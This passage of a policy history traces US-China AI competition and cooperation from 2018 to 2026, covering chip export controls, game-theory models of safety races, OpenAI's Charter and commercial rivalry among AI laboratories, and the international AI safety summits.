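The defence act of August 2018 also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress asked it to study how the United States could keep its technological advantage and to examine trends in international cooperation, according to the preface to the commission's *Final Report*. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the commissioners (The Washington Times, 2021).

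Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was chairman, and Robert Work, who had started Project Maven, was his deputy. The fifteen members included Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; Andrew Moore, the head of AI at Google's cloud business; and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. All four companies sold cloud computing or wanted to sell more of it to the government. Another member, Chris Darby, ran In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology companies on behalf of American intelligence agencies.

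Horvitz, one of the commissioners, had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference and had co-chaired the Partnership on AI. Another commissioner, Jason Matheny, had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Some of the people who had promoted cooperation on AI were now helping to plan how the United States would compete. They may have held the same views on safety as before and seen American leadership as a way to protect it, as Clark had in his 2018 testimony.

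The Commission approved its final report on 1 March 2021. It wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). It also called for doubling federal spending on non-military AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and for keeping American chip-making at least two generations ahead of China's. Schmidt, Work and colleagues presented the recommendations to two House subcommittees on 12 March in their *Joint Written Testimony* (2021).

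*A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's chapter on China, said that the United States was ahead but that China had "a reasonable chance" of overtaking it within ten years. The commissioners wrote that Chinese companies and researchers were integral to the field, and that their progress would not have been a security concern without "a single-party authoritarian regime that threatens American interests". They proposed a council under the vice-president to direct technology policy, and complained that the government was tightening visa rules for the skilled workers it needed.

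The commissioners recommended "targeted disentanglement", or separating the United States and China in a few sensitive industries, and warned that cutting all ties would be costly. The South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China* highlighted this part of the report. The commissioners also proposed a regular high-level dialogue on science and technology, in which the two governments would look for joint projects on problems such as climate change and disaster relief, and raise complaints about uses of AI.

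Their examples for the dialogue did not include preventing accidents with advanced AI. Elsewhere, they urged the United States, China and Russia to promise that only people would decide to use nuclear weapons, and they wanted talks about how AI might make a crisis worse.

The Commission's competitive proposals had more influence than its cooperative ones. In August 2022 Congress provided about $52 billion for the domestic chip industry, but official talks with China on AI began only in 2024.

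### The chip controls of October 2022

In late August 2022 American officials told the chip designers Nvidia and AMD that they would need licences to sell certain chips to China, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*. Nvidia warned investors that it might lose $400 million of sales in one quarter. On 7 October the Commerce Department made such licensing a general rule, which senior officials called a paradigm shift, according to Steptoe's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*.

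The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send advanced computing chips to anyone in China, and officials would normally refuse one. The rule also covered many chips made abroad with American technology, so a company could not avoid it simply by using a factory in Taiwan.

The Bureau required a licence for advanced chips, which it defined by two thresholds. A chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and the number of operations it performed, in trillions a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100, then widely used to train AI models, met both thresholds. It exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second and performed 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 624 × 8 = 4,992.

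Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the chip that exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The A800 could do the same calculations but was less efficient when thousands of chips worked together. A year later the Commerce Department removed the data-exchange test, which brought the A800 under the export controls.

The rule would have had less effect if China could have made such chips itself, so the Bureau of Industry and Security also restricted the equipment for making them. According to the Bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the limits applied to factories making advanced processors (with features of 16 nanometres or below) and certain kinds of memory. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of refusal, while officials would consider those for foreign-owned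 ones case by case. American citizens and residents needed a licence to help an advanced Chinese factory, even with equipment that was not American.

The Bureau gave military and human-rights reasons, writing that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It also cited the industrial target Beijing had set in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030.

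Congress had expected officials to consult the public before controlling an emerging technology. Citing urgency, the Bureau avoided this step by using other powers and invited comments afterwards. It acted alone, although it had briefed allies and said it would adopt a multilateral control if one became available. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chip-making equipment, agreed to similar restrictions in 2023.

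The new licence requirement for chips did not apply to sharing the related technology with foreigners inside the United States, so a Chinese scientist could still work with that technology at an American university. But laboratories in China lost access to the best new chips, whether they were working on missiles, medicine or AI safety.

### Self-reliance and Beijing's account of containment

China had been trying to reduce its dependence on foreign technology long before Huawei's listing. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and launched its Made in China 2025 industrial plan in 2015. American restrictions made the effort more urgent. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, another Chinese telecoms firm, because it had broken a settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE relied on American chips, so it stopped most of its operations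 within weeks. Trump lifted the ban that summer after ZTE agreed to pay a further $1 billion.

Xi told Chinese scientists in May 2018 that China could not obtain key technologies by asking, buying or begging. China's chip fund raised about 200 billion yuan in its second round in 2019. By March 2021, when Schmidt's commission reported, Xi was preparing a five-year plan to make China technologically independent of the West, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Final Recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI* (2021).

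The Chinese government said the United States was using security as a pretext for keeping China down. The day after the chip rule came out, a foreign ministry spokeswoman accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance. China complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and in March 2023 Xi accused the United States and its allies of "containment, encirclement and suppression".

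American officials gave this account some support. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. The government might have restricted only military buyers if it had just wanted to keep chips out of weapons, but Sullivan's aim and the rule were both broader.

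But China was also restricting technology for strategic reasons. In August 2020 it put speech synthesis and personalised recommendation software on its list of controlled exports, while Trump was trying to force the sale of the video app TikTok. Chinese officials prevented or delayed some American checks on where exported goods had gone. China had blocked Google's search engine and Facebook long before the tariffs.

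### The security case

The argument for the controls starts from the fact that the same chip can train a translation program or simulate a nuclear explosion. An exporter cannot tell from an order form which use the buyer intends. Earlier rules often applied only if the seller knew about a forbidden use, and the Bureau argued that military-civil fusion made this much harder to know. If sellers cannot separate civilian from military buyers, and the Chinese government will not reliably let officials check, a rule for all buyers in China may be the only one that works.

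Chips are also easier to control than research or software. *Reimagining Democracy's Defense* (Siddarth, 2023) reviews Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, which describes how only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. A single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the extreme ultraviolet machines. By 2022 the leading AI systems needed thousands of advanced chips, which gave the United States and its allies a means of control that Clark had not foreseen in 2018.

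Scharre rejected the term "arms race" in 2021 but still thought the United States had to lead. He feared that if democracies fell behind, China would spread its methods of surveillance and shape the rules for the technology. The events in Xinjiang gave grounds for this fear. A country that sold surveillance equipment knowing how the police would use it would be partly responsible for that use.

A lead might also make AI development safer. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, suppose that two teams can see each other's capabilities and that the stronger one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the weaker team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e), where e is how much it minds losing. It has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which means that the leader can safely choose

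s = Δ / e

with a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. If export controls raise the lead to 0.3 and nothing else changes, its safety rises to 0.6.

### What the controls did to safety talks

The same formula shows how the controls could backfire. If they widen the lead to 0.3 but also convince China that losing would be a disaster, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1, safety falls to 0.3, below its level before the controls. Nobody can measure these quantities for real countries, and the United States had several competing companies rather than one team. But the calculation shows what the two sides disagreed about: whether the controls slowed China more than they frightened it.

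Siddarth agreed that the United States was well placed to win the contest Scharre described, but thought the risks from AI could be global, like those of climate change. In that case the United States and China would have to coordinate despite their rivalry. Chinese officials who believed Washington wanted the largest possible lead would have good reason to distrust any American proposal to slow AI development or open laboratories to inspection.

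The measures closed some channels for safety talks, as critics say. Visa limits kept students away, and the Xinjiang listings made it harder for American universities to work with some of China's leading AI companies. Institutions such as IEEE also cut contacts that the law allowed. Baidu's exit from the Partnership on AI may be another example.

However, there was little official discussion of AI safety for the trade restrictions to end. Four months before the Xinjiang listings, participants at the San Francisco meeting had noted the lack of any joint mechanism. The unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University began in the month of the listings and continued after the chip controls. Export control law did not restrict published research at any point in this period.

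Other disputes also interrupted contact. In August 2022, two months before the chip rule, Beijing suspended climate talks with Washington and cancelled several military meetings after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

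## 2018 to 2023: the leading laboratories become commercial rivals

The leading American laboratories were also becoming rivals, for reasons that had little to do with China. In April 2018 OpenAI was a non-profit that published most of its research and promised to help any careful competitor that came close to building AGI before it did. Five years later it was selling access to its models and would not disclose the size of its newest one.

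### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

The promise is part of the OpenAI Charter, which Clark attached to his testimony to Congress. It would typically take effect once a safety-conscious rival had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The Charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified. The rival could prove it was close only by revealing its progress, which it would have good reason to hide. OpenAI also made the promise without asking any competitor for the same in return.

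Still, a promise like this could make a race safer by lowering what *Racing to the Precipice* calls enmity, since a team that would gladly help the winner hardly minds losing. But the promise would reassure rivals only if they believed OpenAI meant it.

### The 2019 case for cooperation between companies

A year later, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, three OpenAI researchers examined when companies would keep such commitments (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). They asked why drug companies, which also want to reach the market first, don't usually race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible reason was that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them.

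They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a complex model is, and its developers may not know either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian. Governments would find it hard to write good rules, and companies could avoid them by moving to another country.

If being first is valuable enough, a company that spends less on safety gains ground, and its rivals have a reason to do the same. They may end up in the same order as before, but with more dangerous products. This is a collective action problem, because every company would be better off if all were careful, but none wants to be careful alone. Askell and her co-authors defined cooperation narrowly, as maintaining an acceptable investment in safety, so companies could cooperate and still compete hard on everything else.

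Suppose a company scores *a* if it and its rival are both careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if only the rival is careful, and *d* if neither is. If it thinks the rival will be careful with probability *p*, it should be careful too when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

If, for example, a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2, the condition becomes 4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), so the company should be careful only if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is more than two in three.

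Askell and colleagues identified five factors that make cooperation more likely: greater trust (*p*), a larger gain when both companies are careful (*a*), a smaller loss from being careful alone (*b*), a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival (*c*) and a worse result when nobody is careful (*d*). In this example, moving any one of the other four scores by one point in the direction that favors cooperation lowers the required trust from two-thirds to a half.

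The paper recommends four strategies: correcting mistaken beliefs about AI and about rivals' interests, doing research together, opening more of the development process to outside scrutiny, and rewarding high safety standards. It also compares two American self-regulation schemes. The nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator backs it and can impose penalties.

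Askell and her co-authors acknowledged that their analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage from being first, and that in other industries late entrants often do better. They also treated care as all or nothing and assumed that each company could see what the other was doing.

The paper was written by staff at a leading laboratory who wanted more cooperation. It also reports that researchers shared a great deal informally because the field published so much, but that explicit joint research was "fairly limited in quantity, scale, and scope", especially across institutions and borders.

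### Proposals for checking safety claims

A company can't respond to a rival's caution if it can't tell whether the rival is being careful. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They argued that people trust aircraft because of the laws, technology and institutions that keep flying safe, and that AI had little more than principles. They wanted developers to make claims precise enough for evidence to count against them. The report was itself a large collaboration, with dozens of contributors from OpenAI, Google, the Partnership on AI and many universities.

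"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" makes ten recommendations, including outside audits, "red teams" that look for ways a system could cause harm, payments to people who report flaws, and shared records of accidents. It also recommends audit trails, which would let a regulator trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's crash. The paper says that at least one laboratory should measure in detail the computing power used by a single project, and that governments should pay for enough computing power for academics to check companies' results.

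Developers took up some of these ideas. The Partnership on AI opened a public database of AI incidents in November 2020, and more than 50 outside experts helped OpenAI test GPT-4 before its release in 2023. But a company that recruits its own testers decides what they see and what it does about their findings. Brundage and colleagues accepted that checkable claims would not be enough unless governments and standards bodies also aligned developers' incentives with the public interest.

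### GPT-2 and the argument about publishing

OpenAI had already started to restrict its publishing. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several convincing paragraphs. OpenAI released a small version but withheld the full one because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It then released larger versions in stages, ending in November with the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns).

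Many researchers objected to the staged release. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making it harder for other scientists to reproduce its results. Askell and colleagues defended it as an experiment in responsible publication, and noted that the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had tried something similar with their Grover models. But in August two Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full GPT-2, which showed that one laboratory could delay access by only a few months if others knew how to do the same work.

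By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", releasing successive systems so that society can adapt to each. He was probably right that GPT-2 was not dangerous, but a laboratory that wants to practise withholding dangerous systems should start before it has built one.

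### Microsoft's money and paid access

Larger models needed far more money. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take investment but had to limit investors' returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. According to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*, Microsoft's share of future profits was capped at 100 times its initial investment, and it received no seat on the non-profit's board. The cap would have allowed a return of up to $100 billion, so there was still a strong commercial motive.

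In its announcement, quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but "would mean changing our focus". It planned instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. For years, their agreement also included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. That clause appeared to end in April 2026.

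The deal made the Charter's promise to stop and assist harder to keep. Tech Brew reports that preserving this promise was Dario Amodei's top safety demand during the negotiations. According to the magazine investigation that uncovered the "countries plan", Altman agreed to the demand, but in June Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied that it existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman doesn't remember this. A merger would have been the fullest way to keep the promise, but OpenAI could still have helped a rival without one, for example by lending it staff.

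In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, as a commercial service. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's output, but never got a copy of the model. OpenAI said that it needed the revenue and that it could cut off anyone who misused the service, which it could not do with a published model. Both reasons were sound, and because the same policy now served both safety and profit, outsiders could not tell which mattered more to OpenAI.

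### The founding of Anthropic

Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020. He founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela, Clark and several other former colleagues. Amanda Askell, the first author of the 2019 paper on cooperation, joined them. Amodei's private notes describe growing distrust of Altman and Brockman.

Anthropic's founders argued that they had to build highly capable models to study how to make them safe. OpenAI's founders had justified their laboratory in much the same way. Each group could reasonably think its presence made the field safer, but each also added a competitor. In the simplest case of the racing model, where all teams are equally uncertain and consider losing as bad as a disaster, going from two teams to three lowers each team's safety level from 0.5 to 0.33.

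Anthropic trained an early version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, but at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

### ChatGPT and Google's response

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times later reported that some OpenAI executives had wanted to release it quickly because they feared a rival would launch a chatbot first. By January 2023, ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users, according to one widely quoted estimate.

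Google had demonstrated a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had not opened it to the general public. In December 2022, its leaders told staff that a mistake would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. But its management declared a "code red" that same month, and in January The New York Times described a plan to "recalibrate" the risk Google would accept when it released AI. Google announced a chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day.

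On 7 February 2023, Microsoft introduced a version of its search engine Bing that used OpenAI's technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Anthropic released Claude in March, explaining that the gap between its model and those already available to the public had narrowed. In April, Google announced that it would merge DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

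The companies clearly moved faster, but the evidence that they became less careful is mixed. After the release of GPT-4, Jan Leike, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told board members that companies like Google were learning to "deploy faster and ignore safety problems". He said safety was OpenAI's third priority, behind revenue and more capable models. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far. Four people who worked on or closely with the team later said the team actually got between 1 and 2 per cent. Some researchers believed that the best chips went to profitable work, which OpenAI disputes.

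OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. It also asked forecasters how the launch might intensify competition between laboratories. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this effect, but OpenAI did not delay the release.

### The decline in published detail

In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI described the model's size and design, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Its GPT-4 report left out nearly all of this, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". In the Charter, OpenAI had said that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, but it had not mentioned competition as a reason. The omission went against the recommendation of Brundage and colleagues, several of whom had worked at OpenAI, that laboratories measure and report their use of computing power.

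Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much. He had expected since January 2016 that it would become less open. Google was also becoming less open. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, a senior Google research leader, had told staff to publish papers only after the work had gone into products.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, took the opposite approach in July 2023 and let almost anyone download its Llama 2 model. This also served Meta's interests, because a free model put pressure on competitors that charged for theirs.

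### How well the 2019 paper predicted this

The five factors from the 2019 paper fit these events fairly well.

| Factor | Change between 2019 and 2023 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that others will be careful | Fell | Amodei left OpenAI, and Leike thought other companies were learning to neglect safety |
| Gain if everyone is careful | Little clear change | Every company still wanted public confidence in AI |
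| Loss from being careful alone | Rose | Google and Anthropic held back chatbots while ChatGPT gained users |
| Gain from exploiting others' caution | Rose sharply | ChatGPT's growth, and Microsoft's further investment |
| Loss if nobody is careful | Better recognised | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement in May 2023 about the risk of human extinction |

The gain from moving first probably changed the most. If *c* rises from 3 to 5 in the earlier example, a company does better by being careless whatever its rival does, so trust cannot help. The leaders' shared fear of disaster should have encouraged caution, but companies may give less weight to a distant and disputed danger than to customers they can win this year.

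Trust was low even among people who called for restraint. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it the same month he incorporated a new AI company, xAI.

The good fit supports the theory only modestly, because nobody measured the factors beforehand and a different outcome might have seemed to fit them too. The advantage of being first also didn't last as long as the companies feared. Google and Anthropic released their chatbots months after ChatGPT and still became close competitors of OpenAI. But the companies could not have known this in early 2023, and companies decide whether to race based on what they expect to happen.

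### What cooperation survived

On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, a joint body to support research on the safety of the most capable models, agree on good practice and share information with governments. Its focus was closer to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* than the Partnership on AI's broad agenda had been. Unlike the Partnership, which gave half its board seats to outsiders, the Forum was an industry body. That October it announced a fund of just over $10 million for outside safety research, about a thousandth of the $10 billion that Microsoft had reportedly agreed in January to invest in OpenAI.

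The companies later cooperated somewhat more. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models and published the results, a rare case of competitors inspecting each other's work. The tests were voluntary, however, and neither company had to delay a product because of them.

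In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Amodei had just asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation. Competition law is an obstacle because an agreement to release products more slowly can look like a cartel. Yildirim also reports that the companies' concern about this law made many people suspect ulterior motives. The 2019 paper had already recommended only joint research that complied with antitrust rules.

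### Whether the Charter still holds

The non-profit's directors were best placed to enforce the Charter, but in November 2023 they found that they had little power. They dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and an investor suspended a deal that would have let many of them sell shares. Altman returned in less than five days. Reuters reported that during the crisis the directors asked Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that he declined. The merger would have joined OpenAI to a safety-minded rival, but nobody claimed that the Charter's trigger had occurred.

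OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in August 2026, with the promise worded as it was in 2018. The promise also has some legal backing, because the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which cleared the way for OpenAI to restructure, requires the new for-profit company to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to pursue its mission. The campaign group Not For Private Gain appears to count the promise among the commitments that survived the restructuring. But the memorandum does not list the Charter among the documents that the company needs the non-profit's approval to amend, and it does not specify who would decide that a rival was close enough to AGI.

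Other signs suggest that the promise now carries less weight. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years and finally removed every reference to safety. The magazine that investigated Altman heard from people familiar with OpenAI's governing documents that OpenAI had diluted the Charter until it meant nothing. Altman's principles of April 2026 leave out the promise to stop competing. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such collaboration would let OpenAI remain a competitor throughout.

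If a rival did come close to AGI, OpenAI's non-profit and company boards, which have largely the same members, would probably judge the case. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site, nine of the non-profit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

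## 2023 to 2026: safety summits and open competition between states

While OpenAI, Google and Anthropic competed for customers, governments began holding summits on the dangers of the systems these companies were building. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States had tightened its controls on chip exports to China two weeks earlier, but China still sent a vice-minister of science and technology to the summit. Over the next three years, the two governments often cooperated and competed within the same month, sometimes on the same day.

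### Bletchley and Seoul

Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister, invited China over the objections of some in his own party, including his predecessor Liz Truss. He argued that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers.

In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They named deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control" as possible causes. The OECD and G20 principles of 2019 had paid little attention to loss of control, which then worried mainly the researchers whom *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called futurists. In 2023, the United States and China both acknowledged this risk in writing. But the declaration was non-binding and committed governments to little more than further research and meetings.

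On the second day, ten countries and the European Union met the leading companies and agreed that governments should help test the most capable models before and after release. China had agreed to the summit's principles but was not a party to this agreement. The testing agreement was the part of the summit that came closest to inspection, because companies would have to show officials something they normally kept secret.

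At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This was stronger than anything in the Asilomar principles, because it described a situation in which a company would have to stop. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. The Chinese government took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement.

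### The safety institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. The institutes hired specialists to test models and study how to measure dangerous abilities, such as helping someone plan a cyberattack. Politicians had previously depended on company briefings to learn what AI could do, and the institutes partly solved this problem.

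In November 2024 an international network of AI safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They began testing models together, which helped them find out why two teams could get different results from the same test. This practical work went beyond the shared vocabulary of 2019. However, the institutes had no general power to demand access to a model, so they depended on the companies' consent.

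China was not a member. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions presented their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association.

That month the British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department told the American centre to keep testing for risks such as biological weapons, but also to assess foreign AI systems and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The centre soon published an evaluation that criticised models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Finding flaws in a competitor's model takes the same skills as finding them in an American one, so the same staff could work on both safety and national competition.

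### The Geneva talks

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met in California two weeks after the Bletchley summit. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and State Department led the American delegation, and a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese one.

The White House called the discussion candid and constructive. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides published no joint statement and set no date for another round. On the same day, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese goods, including semiconductors.

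The United States and China held no second round of talks during Biden's presidency, which suggests that neither government gave them much priority. The lack of an agreement at Geneva does not make that meeting a failure, because first meetings between rivals rarely produce one. The two governments did cooperate at the UN General Assembly that year. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI in March, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one in July on helping poorer countries to develop AI.

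In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Schmidt's commission had recommended such a promise in 2021. The agreement was more specific than most texts on AI, and its subject mattered more than almost any other. But neither country was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine, so the agreement was probably shallow by Downs and colleagues' test.

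### The Paris summit

When the third summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, Donald Trump was president again and DeepSeek had released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems at a much lower reported cost. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he was there to discuss AI's opportunities instead of its safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also warned other countries against working with authoritarian governments on AI.

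About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement calling for open, inclusive, ethical and safe AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Vance had criticised excessive regulation, and the British government complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

Their refusal to sign is weaker evidence of a retreat from safety than it may appear, because the Paris statement dealt much less with catastrophic risk than the Bletchley Declaration had. Someone who worried mainly about loss of control could have had good reasons not to sign. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity, partly because it had spent too little time on such risks. China did sign, but the statement did not require it to change anything.

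| Agreement | United States | China | What it asked of the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | In | In | Recognise the risks and keep meeting |
| Bletchley plan for testing, November 2023 | In | Out | Government tests of new models, by consent |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | In | Out | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risks |
| Network of safety institutes, November 2024 | In | Out | Joint tests and research |
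| Paris statement, February 2025 | Out | In | Support open and inclusive AI |

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. As the agenda widened, the name had changed from "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to "AI Action Summit" in Paris and "AI Impact Summit" in Delhi. The wider agenda gave poorer countries more reason to attend but left less time to discuss the dangers that had prompted the first meeting.

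### OpenAI's submission to the White House

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. It wrote that DeepSeek's progress showed the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and described DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled. It presented the contest as democratic AI against the AI of the Chinese Communist Party.

OpenAI used this contest to justify asking for federal protection from the many AI laws that American states were considering, faster construction of data centres and power supplies, and export rules that would help American companies sell to friendly countries. It also asked for the right to train models on copyrighted material. OpenAI argued that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use such data and American ones could not.

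Jack Clark did not mention China in his 2018 testimony for OpenAI. He favoured American leadership and presented it as a way for the United States to coordinate the world's response to AI. In 2025 OpenAI still favoured American leadership, but presented it mainly as a way to stop China from leading. Its requests had also changed, from doctoral places and better measurement to legal protection and infrastructure.

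OpenAI's language may have changed more than its beliefs. Altman had reportedly warned American officials privately about a Chinese project as early as 2017. The Trump administration had also invited comments on a plan to secure American dominance in AI, so any company that wanted something from it had good reason to talk about China. Anthropic's submission the same month also asked for stronger export controls. Still, OpenAI was now publicly making an argument that it had left out of its testimony seven years earlier.

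### The American and Chinese plans of July 2025

The White House published *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan, on 23 July 2025. It began by declaring that the United States was in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan proposed more than ninety measures for faster innovation, more infrastructure and leadership abroad, including removing regulations, selling complete packages of American AI technology to allies, and closing gaps in the export controls. It also told American diplomats to resist Chinese influence in international standards bodies.

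The plan also included safety measures. It supported research into how AI models reach their answers and how people can control them, and it called for the government to test the most advanced systems for national security risks. These measures would help prevent some of the accidents and misuse discussed at Bletchley, but the plan presented them as part of winning the race and did not propose working on them with China.

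Three days later Premier Li Qiang presented China's thirteen-point plan for global AI governance at a conference in Shanghai. The plan gave the United Nations the central role and called for shared safety standards, risk assessments and the exchange of information about threats. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and he proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai.

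China's plan used more cooperative language, but it also served China's interests as a competitor held back by American chip controls. A rule against excluding countries would help China directly, and a new organisation in Shanghai would give Beijing influence over standards, which the American plan was meant to prevent. Neither government offered to limit its AI development if the other did the same.

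### Controls on chips and models

American policy on chip exports was less consistent than talk of a race suggested, and keeping the largest possible lead was not its only aim. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, but it reversed the decision in July. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government.

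In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights, or parameters, of the most powerful unpublished AI models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. But in June 2026 the US government placed export restrictions on Anthropic's models.

Chip controls limit what a rival can build, while limits on access to a model mostly affect who can use what an American company has already built. A company that sells only online access can turn customers away, but a stolen or published model can spread in minutes. Anthropic had already restricted access in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership.

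### The G7 lunch at Évian

At the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, the heads of AI laboratories had lunch with the leaders and asked them for a US-led coalition on standards. This was more direct than most of the recorded briefings of 2016 to 2019. Policy staff did much of that earlier work, although Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman answered British MPs' questions themselves in 2016.

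The request was also more ambitious than earlier ones. In 2016 DeepMind had told the MPs that it was discussing standards with other companies, and in 2018 Clark had asked the US government to host discussions of norms. At Évian the laboratories wanted governments to organise the work jointly. Such a coalition could achieve more than the Partnership on AI, because governments can turn a standard into law.

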